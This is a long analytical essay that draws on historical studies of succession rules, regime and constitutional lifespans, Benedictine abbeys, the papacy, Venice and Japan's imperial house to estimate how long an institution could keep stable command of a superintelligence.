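A drawback of primogeniture was that it gave power to whoever was born first, however young or incompetent. Kokkonen and Sundell found that it initially increased the risk that a foreign enemy would depose the monarch, and reduced it only after 200 to 300 years. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, 10 were still independent at the end of the period, and only one, Mallorca, was conquered. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Geography explains some of this, since Byzantium, Serbia and Bosnia lay in the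 path of the Ottomans, and Kiev lay in the path of the Mongols.

The other eight primogeniture states disappeared peacefully, mostly because one person inherited two crowns. A peaceful merger could end a body's separate command of a superintelligence as completely as a conquest could.

### Europe, the Islamic world and China

Succession rules are not the only explanation for long reigns. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares Christian kings in Western Europe with Muslim sultans. Their reigns were about equally long in the 8th century, but the kings' reigns then grew longer relative to the sultans'. Its online appendix covers 1,574 rulers. Kings who came to power in the 8th century were 14 percentage points more likely than sultans to lose the throne to conquest or overthrow. Kings who came to power from the 10th century to the 15th were 14 to 35 points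 less likely to, depending on the century.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the change to the way rulers recruited soldiers. European kings relied on landholding nobles, who could bargain with them, while sultans relied on mamluks, soldiers bought abroad as slaves who held little land of their own. The appendix to their paper has a simple model of why this would matter. Suppose the soldiers together control a share g of the country's wealth, and a revolt would succeed with probability p. A successful revolt gives them all the wealth and a failed one leaves them with nothing, so on average revolting is worth p and staying loyal is worth g. They revolt if p is greater than g, so soldiers who control half the wealth revolt only if they have a better than even chance of winning.

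Western Europe and the Islamic world differed in many ways besides military recruitment, which weakens the comparison. Blaydes and Chaney ruled out state size as an explanation by showing that, after 1000, it had no clear relationship with the length of rulers' reigns. They also found that reigns in Japan started to lengthen around 1142, about when feudal institutions appeared there. That result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1% level. In *Muslim conquest and institutional formation*, Ahmed compared changes in conquered and unconquered territories and found that Muslim conquest altered institutions, which provides some support for an early step in the argument.

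Blaydes and Chaney also argue that the rise of parliaments made kings safer once feudalism had spread, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared different countries, kings in those with parliaments faced about half the hazard of deposition. The difference disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time, so countries with parliaments may have been safer for kings for some other reason.

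In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) rejects the premise that European rulers were unusually stable. He compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800 and attributes their survival to marriage and inheritance customs, which earlier work had neglected. Reign lengths are consistent with his view. The monarchs in Kokkonen and Sundell's data ruled for an average of about 16 years across all three succession rules, only slightly longer than the 14 years for Chinese emperors.

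Wang argues that hereditary rule needs a supply of heirs. European kings could have only one wife at a time and could not easily divorce her, so some had no son. In Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Wang reports that Chinese emperors had about seven sons on average. A rule that names the heir in advance is useless when nobody qualifies, and the same would be true of a charter that requires an institution's next head to come from a very small group.

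### Rulers who do not age

Stopping dictators from ageing might postpone the dangers of succession by only a few years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg described how he estimated the effect. He fitted a Cox model to databases of political leaders and then removed the effect of age for the most authoritarian ones. Dictators held power for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have held it for about four years more. He said the gain was small because relatively few dictators die at home in bed and most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

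Sandberg gave this estimate in conversation. He didn't name the databases, give a sample size or margin of error, or refer to a published paper, so the estimate is better treated as a rough figure from someone who has looked at the data.

Taken at face value, this result suggests that eternal dictators are very unlikely. If abolishing ageing raised dictators' mean tenure from 12 years to 16, and their risk of losing power were constant over time, the share still in power after a century would rise about eightfold, from about 0.02% to about 0.2% (exp(−100/16)).

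But the hazard probably isn't constant. Sandberg said that new dictators face a high risk, which drops once they have removed their competitors and then slowly climbs, partly because of ageing. Without ageing, a dictator who got through the early years would stay fairly safe. If the hazard were 15% a year for the first five years and 3.8% afterwards, the mean would still be 16 years, but about 1.3% of dictators would last a century, more than six times as many as with a constant hazard.

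An average is also a poor guide to the few most durable dictators, who are the ones that matter for a plan measured in centuries. Every ruler in the databases had a normal human lifespan, so no model fitted to them can show what happens in a dictator's second century of power. Although 2% of ageless dictators ruling for 1,000 years would alone add about 20 years to the mean, a gain of only four years therefore does not rule them out.

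Agelessness would also change the incentives of heirs and supporters. Primogeniture appears to work because the son can expect to inherit while he is still fairly young. An ageless king's son would never inherit, so he would have more reason to stage a coup. But the king's supporters would have less reason to worry about what happens after his death.

Recent trends suggest that Sandberg's four years could be too low for current dictators. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a conference paper, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed at around 55. He considers three explanations:

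- Better medicine keeps dictators alive for longer.
- Dictators have become better at avoiding removal.
- Dictators are older when they come to power.

Nyrup finds more support for attributing the trend to better medicine and better ways of avoiding removal than to rulers taking power later in life. He links the trend to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

If dictators have become harder to remove, ageing accounts for a larger share of their exits, and ending it would extend their rule by more. Sandberg's mean times in power, 12 years with ageing and 16 without, imply that dictators face a hazard of about 2.1% a year from ageing and 6.3% from other causes. If the hazard from other causes were halved, the mean would be 19 years with ageing and 32 without. Ending ageing would then add 13 years instead of four, and 4.4% of ageless dictators would last a century. The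 halving is only an illustration, since Nyrup's abstract doesn't include a figure for how far the risk of removal has fallen.

### Counting the handovers

Chinese emperors reigned for 14 years on average. An institution whose heads last that long has about 21 handovers in 300 years. A handover is safe if it leaves the institution's purpose and the limits on its power intact. If each handover has a 97% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that all 21 are safe is 0.97^21, or about 53%. It would be 11% if each handover had a 90% chance of being safe, and 81% if each had a 99% chance. For a 90% chance that all 21 are safe, each would need about a 99.5% chance.

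None of these studies measures how often a handover is safe in this sense, so 0.97 is only an example. The closest thing they measure is deposition. Under primogeniture, 84% of European monarchs avoided it and the average reign was 21.6 years, so 300 years would contain about 14 reigns. The chance that all 14 end without deposition is 0.84^14, or about 9%. Under election there would be about 24 reigns, each with a 51% chance of avoiding deposition, and the chance that all 24 do is less than one in a million.

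Depositions are an imperfect measure of unsafe handovers. England deposed several kings and remained a monarchy with much the same laws. Henry VIII inherited the throne peacefully in 1509 but later took the English church out of the pope's authority. He would have been a greater threat than many usurpers to founders who wanted the English crown to keep defending the papacy.

These calculations also assume that each handover is independent of the last. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, a monarch whose predecessor had been overthrown by domestic opponents faced an 80% higher hazard of deposition. Because depositions clustered in this way, more than 9% of primogeniture monarchies should have gone 300 years without one, but a monarchy that had just had its first was at greater risk of another.

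Venice went through 67 doges between 1354 and the end of the republic in 1797, one every six or seven years. If the republic had had a 97% chance of surviving each handover, its chance of surviving all of them would have been about 13%. Venetian elections were probably safer than that, though people choose Venice as an example because it lasted.

An institution can also reduce the number of handovers. If each head serves 29 years instead of 14, the chance that every handover in 300 years is safe rises from 53% to about 73%, the same improvement as halving the risk of each handover. The simplest way to lengthen terms is to appoint younger people, but then a bad leader stays in charge twice as long.

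## Modern regimes and written constitutions

A regime can survive its leader's death. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from his inner circle, quickly replaced him. The same group stayed in control and followed the same basic rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) use this case in presenting their dataset of autocracies, because a list of leaders would show an ending in 1981 even though the regime continued. Founders who want an institution to command a superintelligence for centuries could accept many such successions, as long as the regime, or the charter that limits it, lasts. Political scientists have tracked both regimes and constitutions across most of the world since 1789.

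### Counting regimes

The largest record of regimes is the Historical Regimes Data. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) used it in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* to study more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other polities up to 2016. In the journal version, Knutsen, Djuve and Wig (2020) counted more than 2,000.

Djuve and colleagues define a regime by its informal rules as well as its formal ones. Where a dictator ignores the written rules, they look at the coalition that supports him, so a coup by one junta against another can start a new regime. A regime doesn't end when a government loses a fair election or when a country lowers its voting age from 20 to 18. But they do count a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults. Some of the regime endings they count would therefore not trouble anyone who had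 relied on the old government.

Geddes and colleagues set a higher threshold. Their dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, according to the QoG Institute in Gothenburg, which lists political datasets. For the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count those 280 regimes plus 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Since the country-years are the same, the average lifespan in Djuve and colleagues' dataset must be only about half as long.

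Iran shows where the difference comes from. Geddes and colleagues record one regime from 1925 until the last shah fled in 1979. Djuve and colleagues split those years at the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of August 1953, which removed Mohammad Mosaddeq, an elected prime minister with real power. A shah remained on the throne until 1979, which could have satisfied anyone who wanted only that, but people who had relied on Mosaddeq lost him in 1953.

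### How long regimes last

In the larger dataset, the number of polities rises from about 80 to about 180 over 228 years, which gives roughly 30,000 combined years of observation. Around 1,700 regimes ended in that time, so a regime's risk of ending averaged roughly 5% to 6% a year. If that risk were constant, the half-life would be 12 to 14 years.

A half-life of this kind depends heavily on what counts as an ending. Polity IV is a dataset on how countries with more than 500,000 people were governed between 1800 and 2010. If an arrangement ends whenever a country changes how it picks its chief executive, how freely opponents can compete or how tightly the executive is bound, half of all arrangements in the dataset end within 6.6 years. If only the method of picking the executive matters, half of full hereditary monarchies end within about 32 years and half of all periods of competitive elections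 within about 17. States in which a small elite picks the leader, such as communist one-party states, have a half-life similar to that of electoral regimes, but the survivors break down faster later on.

The figure for elections is low partly because it includes many young and incomplete democracies. In Djuve and colleagues' models, consolidated democracies were the regimes least likely to end. Risk peaked at a score of about 0.3 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Their formula for 1789 to 2014 gives a regime at 0.3 about twice the yearly odds of ending as a regime at 0, and about 18 times the odds of one at 0.9.

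One explanation is that a half-democratic government is too weak to suppress its opponents and too closed to give them a legal way to win. Another is that countries pass through the middle of the scale while they are already changing. Djuve and colleagues count short transitional regimes separately, so some of the danger in the middle may only reflect the brevity of transitions. The figures at the two ends also depend on the assumption that risk follows a smooth curve.

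Geddes argued that, among autocracies, party regimes outlast military regimes and personalist ones, in which one leader controls policy and appointments himself. Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), builds on this view, adding that regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party against its own dictator. A party that can bargain with its leader gives his allies some protection from him. This is a reason to give an institution that commands a superintelligence a body of members who can discipline its head, although the party regimes that show the advantage have lasted far less than three centuries.

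The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from November 1917 to December 1991. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors held the presidency for 71 years, until 2000. As of October 2026, the Chinese Communist Party has ruled the mainland for 77 years, and North Korea's regime has existed for 78, though three generations of one family have led it and it could just as well count as a dynasty. Mass parties are too recent for any party regime to have lasted 300 years, so we can't infer from these ages whether one could, but several of the most durable ended in their eighth decade.

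The longest-lasting regimes in the Historical Regimes Data are monarchies and similar orders. Djuve's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Regime Transitions Revisited*, dates Japan's Tokugawa shogunate from January 1615 to January 1868, almost 253 years. At the other extreme, General Alberto Natusch ruled Bolivia for 16 days in 1979. How long a regime lasts depends at least as much on the country as on the type of regime. Bolivia went through 43 regime changes between 1825 and 2019, one every four and a half years on average, while Sweden has had seven regimes since 1789 and Japan six.

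### What ends them

Coups and foreign interventions brought down roughly half of all regimes, and popular revolts only 5%, according to Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* In most of the remaining cases, people already in office at least partly guided the change. The paper's examples include the fall of the French Fourth Republic in 1958 and Spain's transition after Franco's death.

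The share of endings from within needs careful interpretation. The most common category in the working paper is guided change other than liberalisation, slightly ahead of military coups. It covers monarchies that became republics, kingdoms that merged, new rules of succession and colonies that gained self-rule. Decolonisation must account for many of these cases, and a colonial administration that hands over to a new state is a poor model for an institution that rewrites its own rules.

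Colonial handovers can't explain the recent pattern, though. Djuve finds that incumbents led more than half of all regime changes after the fall of the Soviet Union. Some of them democratised their countries. Others, such as Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus in 1996, used constitutional changes to consolidate personal rule. Self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power, are rare in her data but have not become rarer.

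Djuve also reports that takeovers by incumbents were most common where limits on the executive were moderate. She argues that moderate limits give a leader a reason to remove them but are too weak to stop him. A leader with no limits has nothing to gain from a takeover, and one who faces a powerful court and parliament will probably fail. If she is right, a charter that places moderate limits on whoever commands a superintelligence could be the least stable kind. However, her evidence is observational, and a country may have moderate limits because its leader has already begun to dismantle strong ones.

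In the model for 1789 to 2014, doubling a country's income per head lowers the yearly odds of a breakdown by about 12%, and faster growth also lowers them. When Djuve and colleagues compared each country only with itself, the growth result held, but the income result became too uncertain to rely on. Income mattered most for uprisings. Doubling it goes with 37% lower odds of losing power in an uprising, but has no clear relationship with defeat in war or with changes that incumbents guide.

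Regime breakdowns also cluster in time. In a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of existing regimes broke down, compared with about 20% in 1848 and nearly as many in the years right after each world war. Using a change-point model, which estimates when an average rate shifts, Djuve and colleagues found two long periods of frequent breakdown, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer period. The unstable periods cover about three quarters of the time between 1798 and 2016, so a forecast based only on the decades since 1995 would underestimate the risk to an institution meant to last for centuries.

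Each cause has become more and less common at different times. Coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, nearly vanished in the 1860s and returned a decade later. They peaked in the 1960s and 1970s and then declined. In early 2020, Djuve and colleagues warned that it would be naive to think coups were a thing of the past. Soldiers have since seized power in several countries, including Mali, Myanmar, Niger and, in October 2025, Madagascar. In Syria, rebels ended the Assad family's rule in December 2024, 54 years after the coup that began it.

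Specialists who work with these data forecast over much shorter periods than a plan for centuries would need. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a conference paper, describes machine-learning models that were trained on more than 230 years of regime changes and estimate each country's risk over the following three years.

### How long constitutions last

A regime and its constitution can end at different times. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 but stayed authoritarian for most of that time. Chile became a democracy but kept the constitution of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, with large amendments. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that only about half of new constitutions took effect within three years of a major move towards or away from democracy.

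Researchers collected every national constitution they could find in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended when the country replaced it without following its amendment procedure, or formally suspended it. Of the 792 constitutional systems they identified, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. They left out the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution.

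Estimates of a written constitution's typical lifespan vary, though most come from the same three researchers, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. A 2006 draft of their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight. The 2007 version gives a mean of 17 years and a survival curve in which half of constitutions have ended by age 18. According to the publisher's description of their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than nine years. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, has the same sentence on its page about the book, but with "nineteen" instead of "nine".

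Nineteen years is almost certainly the right figure, because it agrees with the survival curve, which accounts for the fact that 192 of the constitutions are still in force. The lower figures seem to come from averages that treat those constitutions as if they had ended on the last day of the study. The mean of 17 years must be one of these, because half of constitutions survive to 18 years and about a fifth survive to 50, so the true mean has to be well above 18.

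If the 792 systems had lasted an average of 17 years, they had existed for about 13,500 years in total. Dividing the 600 endings by that total gives a rough hazard of 4.5% a year, which implies a mean life of 22 years and a half-life of 15 or 16. That half-life is close to what the survival curve shows and well above nine years.

The regional averages in the 2007 paper probably have the same flaw. They are 32 years for Western Europe, 19 for Asia, 12.4 for Latin America and 10.2 for Africa. Most African states became independent around 1960 or later, so few of their constitutions could have lasted more than 46 years by 2006, however stable they were. The order of the regions may still be right, because 15% of constitutions in Latin America and Africa ended within a year.

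The yearly risk that a constitution ends is no higher in its first two years than over its first 18 as a whole. Elkins and colleagues describe infant mortality as high because about 7% of constitutions don't reach their second birthday, but that is 3.6% a year, compared with the 3.9% that the survival curve implies for the whole period up to 18. From 18 to 50 the average falls to between 2% and 3% a year, depending on whether 19% or 25% of constitutions reach 50 (the paper gives both figures). Within the first 50 years, the risk peaks at around ten and again at around 35, and constitutions start to look secure only as they near 50. Too few last longer than that to say much about the risk at later ages, though Sweden replaced one that had lasted 165 years.

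If a constitution's annual risk of ending stayed at 2% to 3% after age 50, between 4% and 8% of constitutions would last 100 years. By 2014, only 14 of about 900, or less than 2%, had lasted that long, but most of the 900 were written too recently to have reached that age.

Constitutions have not become more durable over time. Those written from 1919 to 1944 were more likely to end than earlier ones, and those written after 1945 were even more likely to end. This result is more reliable than the raw averages because it comes from a survival model that accounts for constitutions still in force and adjusts for wars, coups, wealth and other differences between countries.

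### Why flexible constitutions live longer

Elkins and colleagues assume that a head of government sometimes wants more power than the constitution allows. Whether he breaks the rules depends on what he would gain and whether anyone would stop him. A court has no army, so the people who might stop him are mostly citizens and other members of the elite. Each of them prefers to resist if the others do and to keep quiet if they don't. A written limit helps because they can all see at the same time when the leader has crossed it. It works only if people know the text and care about it, which is why Elkins and colleagues expected constitutions to last longer when the public had taken part in making them.

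A leader who decides to go ahead anyway can amend the constitution, get a court to reinterpret it, or discard it. He has less reason to discard a constitution that is easy to amend or reinterpret.

To test this, they needed a measure of how easily a country can amend its constitution. They couldn't simply count amendments, because political turmoil may cause both amendments and replacements. Instead, they estimated how much each feature of the written procedure, such as the required majority or the number of bodies that must agree, changed the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then predicted that chance for each constitution from its procedure alone, holding everything else at the average.

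A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. These chances correspond to constant hazards of about 0.7% and 4.1% a year, or half-lives of 97 and 17 years. Apart from ease of amendment, the most influential design feature was a court with the power of constitutional review, which also helped constitutions last longer. That fits the theory, since such a court can adapt the text without a formal amendment. It may also help to explain the survival of the United States constitution, which is hard to amend and has been in force since 1789.

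Evidence that public participation helps constitutions last is weaker. Constitutions ratified by referendum or by an elected convention lasted longer in democracies, but not in autocracies, where a referendum may mean little. Elkins and colleagues had only indirect signs of participation in drafting, such as whether a foreign power occupied the country or whether the country was becoming more democratic. Movement toward democracy had only a marginal effect.

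Contrary to expectation, longer constitutions lasted slightly longer, even though a long text should contain more rules that a leader might find inconvenient. Brazil's 1988 constitution had more than 41,000 words and has outlived the typical Latin American constitution by a wide margin. Its drafters accepted proposals from ordinary citizens, so length may sometimes be a by-product of participation.

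A flexible constitution survives partly because leaders can get what they want from it, so the finding about amendments is bad news for founders who want fixed terms. Elkins and colleagues illustrate this with leaders who overcame term limits, either by discarding the constitution or by amending it. Getúlio Vargas, who could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, annulled it in 1937. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, whose legislatures stood in the way of an amendment, oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. In the 1990s and after, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had the limit amended instead, and their constitutions survived.

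Mexico's 1917 constitution banned re-electing a president, and that limit held, but only narrowly. Congress relaxed the ban in the 1920s so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Congress later restored the ban.

Small amendments also add up. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional texts on 92 features and measured how closely each new version matched the old one. The correlation was 0.98 after a year with amendments and 0.53 after a replacement. If each year with amendments changed the text by the same amount, in a direction unrelated to earlier changes, about 31 such years would leave it as different from the original as a typical replacement (0.98^31 is 0.53). This is only an illustration, since real amendments may cancel out or concentrate on a few articles. But a charter meant to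 last three centuries could easily have 31 years with amendments.

### Does design deserve the credit?

Stability may lead countries to write flexible constitutions. Rival parties that trust each other can agree to an easy amendment procedure, and for the same reason they have little cause to replace the constitution. Drafters who expect a power grab have reason to make amendment difficult, and the power grab may happen anyway. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned amendments for ten years, and the country replaced it in 1831. The ban may have provoked the replacement, or both may have resulted from the turmoil of a new state.

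Elkins and colleagues adjusted for ethnic divisions, economic development, the level of democracy, the age of the state and a list of crises, but none of these variables measures trust between rivals. Their model also pools all countries. A more convincing test would follow the same country under easy and difficult amendment procedures, as Kokkonen and Sundell did with laws of succession, although the reasons for changing the procedure could still distort the result.

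The definition of a new constitution also poses a problem. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times through the formal amendment procedure. The 2007 coding rule counts a rewrite as a new constitution only if the country ignored its amendment procedure. When amendment is easy, some radical rewrites therefore don't count as deaths, and flexible constitutions would appear to last longer even if flexibility prevented no upheaval. The correlation of 0.98 suggests that such rewrites are uncommon, so the coding rule can't fully explain why flexible constitutions appear to last longer.

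The statistics are also less certain than they appear. Elkins and colleagues filled gaps in their data with yearly averages and acknowledge that this makes the margins of error too small. They also didn't adjust those margins to account for ease of amendment being an estimate.

Still, a yearly hazard of 4.1% is nearly six times one of 0.7%, and only a strong hidden difference between countries could produce the whole gap. Some of the gap probably reflects a real effect, but how much is unknown. Founders who copied a flexible procedure into a setting without trust should expect a half-life much shorter than 97 years. The referendum result supports this, since the same clause went with longer lives in democracies but made no difference in dictatorships.

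### Norway since 1814

Norway has the second-oldest written national constitution still in force, after that of the United States. An assembly at Eidsvoll adopted it in May 1814, and by November the Norwegian parliament had already revised it to allow a union with Sweden. Legislators have since amended it hundreds of times. Amending it is moderately difficult. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority, and a general election must take place between the proposal and the vote, so no single parliament can both propose and pass one.

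The founders also tried to protect the constitution's core with a clause that forbids amendments that contradict its principles or alter its spirit. People drafting a charter for a superintelligence might want a similar clause.

Norway's ban on amendments that alter the constitution's spirit did not stop the largest shift of power in the constitution's history. The 1814 text let the king choose his own ministers. In 1884, after parliament had used an impeachment trial to remove a government, the king had to appoint one that the parliamentary majority would accept, and later kings did the same. Nobody had amended the article on the king's choice, so the ban never applied. Parliament wrote the new rule into the text only in 2007.

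## Institutions that lasted many centuries

Even Norway's constitution is only a little over 200 years old. The usual examples of institutions that lasted 500 or 1,000 years are the papacy, the Republic of Venice and the Japanese imperial house. They show that an institution can last that long, but not how likely that is, because people chose them for having lasted. To estimate the likelihood, we need a group for which we also have records of the failures, such as Benedictine monasteries.

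### Benedictine abbeys

In *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2010) collected the founding and closing dates of every men's Benedictine abbey that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. These abbeys, self-governing monasteries each led by an abbot, lasted almost 500 years on average, and internal failures ended only about a quarter of them.

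An earlier working paper, *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008), lists 133 abbeys with a mean lifetime of 604 years before adjustments. Rost and colleagues then excluded the years before 1000, when a distinctly Benedictine way of life had not yet developed. This removed 14 abbeys. They also ignored temporary closures, but counted an abbey as two if it closed completely and later reopened, as Metten in Bavaria did in 1803 and 1840. The result was 150 foundations with a mean lifetime of 463 years.

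| What happened | Foundations | Share | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside force closed it | 79 | 53% | 568 years |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 13% | 387 years |
| Became a collegiate church, whose clergy could own private property | 11 | 7% | 313 years |
| Loss of control, including hostile takeovers | 9 | 6% | 325 years |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 4% | 540 years |
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 17% | 287 years so far |

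The mean of 463 years is too low because it treats the 25 surviving abbeys as if they had closed in 2008. The 150 abbeys existed for about 69,400 years in total and had 125 closures. That is a closure rate of 0.18% a year and a mean lifespan of about 555 years, nearly twice the mean for Ciliberti's empires. Internal failures occurred about once per 1,700 years of an abbey's existence. At that rate, an institution would have an 84% chance of lasting 300 years without one.

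A constant yearly risk of closure fits the abbeys badly, because many of them closed at the same time. Nearly 50 of the 125 closures came in 1802 and 1803, when German rulers seized church property to make up for land they had lost to France. Many others came during the Reformation in the 16th century. An abbey founded in 1100 that survived the Reformation would probably last about 700 years, whether its monks ran it well or badly. So the average lifetime depends heavily on how long it took rulers to turn against monasteries. The closures are also a warning against relying on several similar institutions as a safeguard, since one political decision ended dozens of abbeys at once.

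It isn't always clear whether an abbey closed because of outside force or its own failings. Weissenohe closed in 1554, during the Reformation, with debts, poor discipline and too few recruits. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that the abbeys' wealth and bad reputation may have helped turn people against them.

They credit the low rate of internal failure to several features of Benedictine government:

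- Candidates live in the monastery for a few months, spend a year on probation and then take temporary vows for three years. The monks vote on whether to admit them as full members.
- Full members elect the abbot and vote on important business decisions.
- Monks share a written rule, which dates from the sixth century, and go on studying it for the rest of their lives.
- Every four or five years, delegates from the abbey's regional association inspect it. They examine the accounts, interview the monks and look for abuses of authority.

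These features may well help, but the study has no comparison group. The abbeys that failed had the same rule and much the same offices as those that survived, so we can't tell from their lifetimes which feature mattered. Rost and colleagues take the absence of internal failures in their sample since 1862 as a sign of efficient governance. But few abbeys remained by then, and their years of existence between 1862 and 2008 add up to only about 2,800. Even at the older failure rate, there was about a one in five chance of no failures in that time.

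### The papacy

Catholic tradition counts the popes from the apostle Peter, who is supposed to have died in Rome in the 60s AD. By that count, the office is more than 1,950 years old. Many historians think a group of elders led the Roman church at first, with no single bishop until sometime in the second century.

The office has existed ever since, but at times nobody held it or several people claimed it. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals took almost three years to choose a successor. From 1378 to 1417 there were two rival popes, and eventually three, each with his own cardinals and supporters among Europe's kings. A catalogue of institutions would probably show no break in those years, but 39 years of rival claimants would have been a serious problem for a superintelligence ordered to obey the pope.

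Early popes relied on outside protectors, who expected a say in choosing the pope. Byzantine emperors claimed the right to confirm papal elections in the sixth and seventh centuries. Frankish kings defended Rome in the eighth century and gave the popes land in central Italy. Local noble families controlled the office for much of the tenth century. In 1046, the German king Henry III had three rival claimants removed and installed his own candidate. Popes were far more independent in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when they could sometimes force a king to back down.

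The rules for choosing a pope changed mostly in response to failures like these. Until 1059 the clergy and people of Rome chose the pope, at least in theory. A decree of that year gave the leading role to the cardinals, and from 1179 a candidate needed two thirds of their votes. The long vacancy after 1268 led to the conclave, an election held in locked seclusion. The cardinals were meeting in the town of Viterbo, whose magistrates eventually locked them in and cut their food to bread and water. The cardinals still took more than a year after that to choose a pope, and succeeded only by handing the decision to a committee of six. The new pope, Gregory X, made the conclave mandatory in 1274. Popes suspended the rule within a few years, but elections have followed something like it since 1294.

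The role of the popes has changed just as much. They governed a state in central Italy for more than 1,000 years, though for its last two decades it depended on a French garrison. In July 1870 a church council declared the pope infallible when he formally defines doctrine. The French troops left that summer, and in September the Italian army took Rome. Since 1929 a treaty with Italy has guaranteed the pope a territory of less than half a square kilometre, but his authority within the church is greater than that of most medieval popes.

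### Venice and its doges

Venetian tradition dated the first doge, or head of state, to 697, which would make the republic 1,100 years old when Napoleon's army ended it in May 1797. The Venetians probably elected their first doge in 726, when Venice still belonged to the Byzantine Empire.

Venice's constitution changed a great deal over that time. Early doges had almost royal powers, and several tried to pass the office to their sons. Opponents killed, blinded or deposed many of them. In 1172, after a mob killed another doge, the Great Council replaced the popular assembly as the main power in the state. From 1297 the council restricted its membership, which became hereditary. A dataset of regimes might well record one regime ending in 1172 and another in 1297.

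The doges of Venice gradually lost most of their power to the councils around them. History Walks Venice's *The Doge* traces this decline through the written promise each new doge had to sign, which listed the limits on his office. The earliest surviving versions run to about a dozen pages, and the last doge's ran to more than 300. Fordham University's online sourcebook, in its introduction to a medieval account of an election, describes the doge as having "much magnificence, but little real power".

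From 1268 until the end of the republic, Venetians chose the doge through a sequence of lotteries and votes. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the ten rounds:

1. A lottery picks 30 members of the Great Council.
2. A second lottery reduces the 30 to 9.
3. The 9 choose 40 people, each of whom needs at least 7 votes.
4. A lottery reduces the 40 to 12.
5. The 12 choose 25 people, each of whom needs at least 9 votes.
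6. A lottery reduces the 25 to 9.
7. The 9 choose 45 people, each of whom needs at least 7 votes.
8. A lottery reduces the 45 to 11.
9. The 11 choose 41 people, each of whom needs at least 9 votes.
10. The 41 elect the doge, who needs at least 25 votes.

The purpose seems to have been to stop one family from installing its own candidate and taking permanent control. Suppose two factions split the Great Council 60 to 40. In the third round, the larger faction can fill all 40 places without votes from the smaller one only if it holds at least 7 of the 9 seats, and the lotteries would give it that many only about 23% of the time. The lotteries also made bribery harder, because nobody knew in advance whom to bribe, and the Venetians kept the electors isolated.

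Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, found that the procedure gave minorities some chance while favouring the more popular candidates. Molinari argues that it shared representation more fairly between factions and so may have made the republic more stable. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, give some of the credit for that stability to the large majority needed in the last round. Under simple majority rule, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no result is final. A high enough threshold prevents such cycles if voters' preferences are distributed in certain ways.

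All of this is good evidence about how the procedure worked as a voting system, but much weaker evidence that it kept the republic alive. By the later centuries, a faction that captured the election would have won an office with little power. Venice had other advantages, including a lagoon that armies found hard to cross, a strong fleet and, from the 11th century, trading privileges from its Byzantine allies.

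The families of the Great Council are a better precedent for a commanding institution than the doge. Together they held real power for 500 years, though smaller bodies, such as the Senate and the Council of Ten, made most of the important decisions. During expensive wars, they broke their own membership rule and admitted new families who had helped to pay. Nobody inside Venice ever overthrew them, but in 1797, with a French army at the edge of the lagoon, they voted to abolish their own government.

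### The Japanese imperial house

By tradition, the emperor Jimmu founded Japan's imperial house in 660 BCE. Historians regard the earliest emperors as legendary and are reasonably confident of the line only from about the sixth century, so it has lasted around 1,500 years. The line split from 1336 to 1392, when two branches of the family had rival emperors.

Emperors governed in person for only a small part of that time. From the 9th century to the 11th, regents from the Fujiwara family, who married their daughters to emperors, usually ran the court. Retired emperors then took over much of the regents' power. From the late 12th century until 1868, military leaders, many of them shoguns, usually held the most power, except during a short attempt at direct imperial rule in the 1330s. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor sovereign again, though ministers and generals made most decisions.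 Under the 1947 constitution, he is a symbol of the state with no powers of government.

The emperor's weakness probably protected the imperial house. A regent or shogun who ruled in the emperor's name gained legitimacy from him and had little to gain by removing him. In 1945 the American occupiers also kept the emperor, partly because they thought he would make Japan easier to govern. Geography helped too. No foreign army had conquered Japan before 1945, and the Mongol invasions of 1274 and 1281 both failed.

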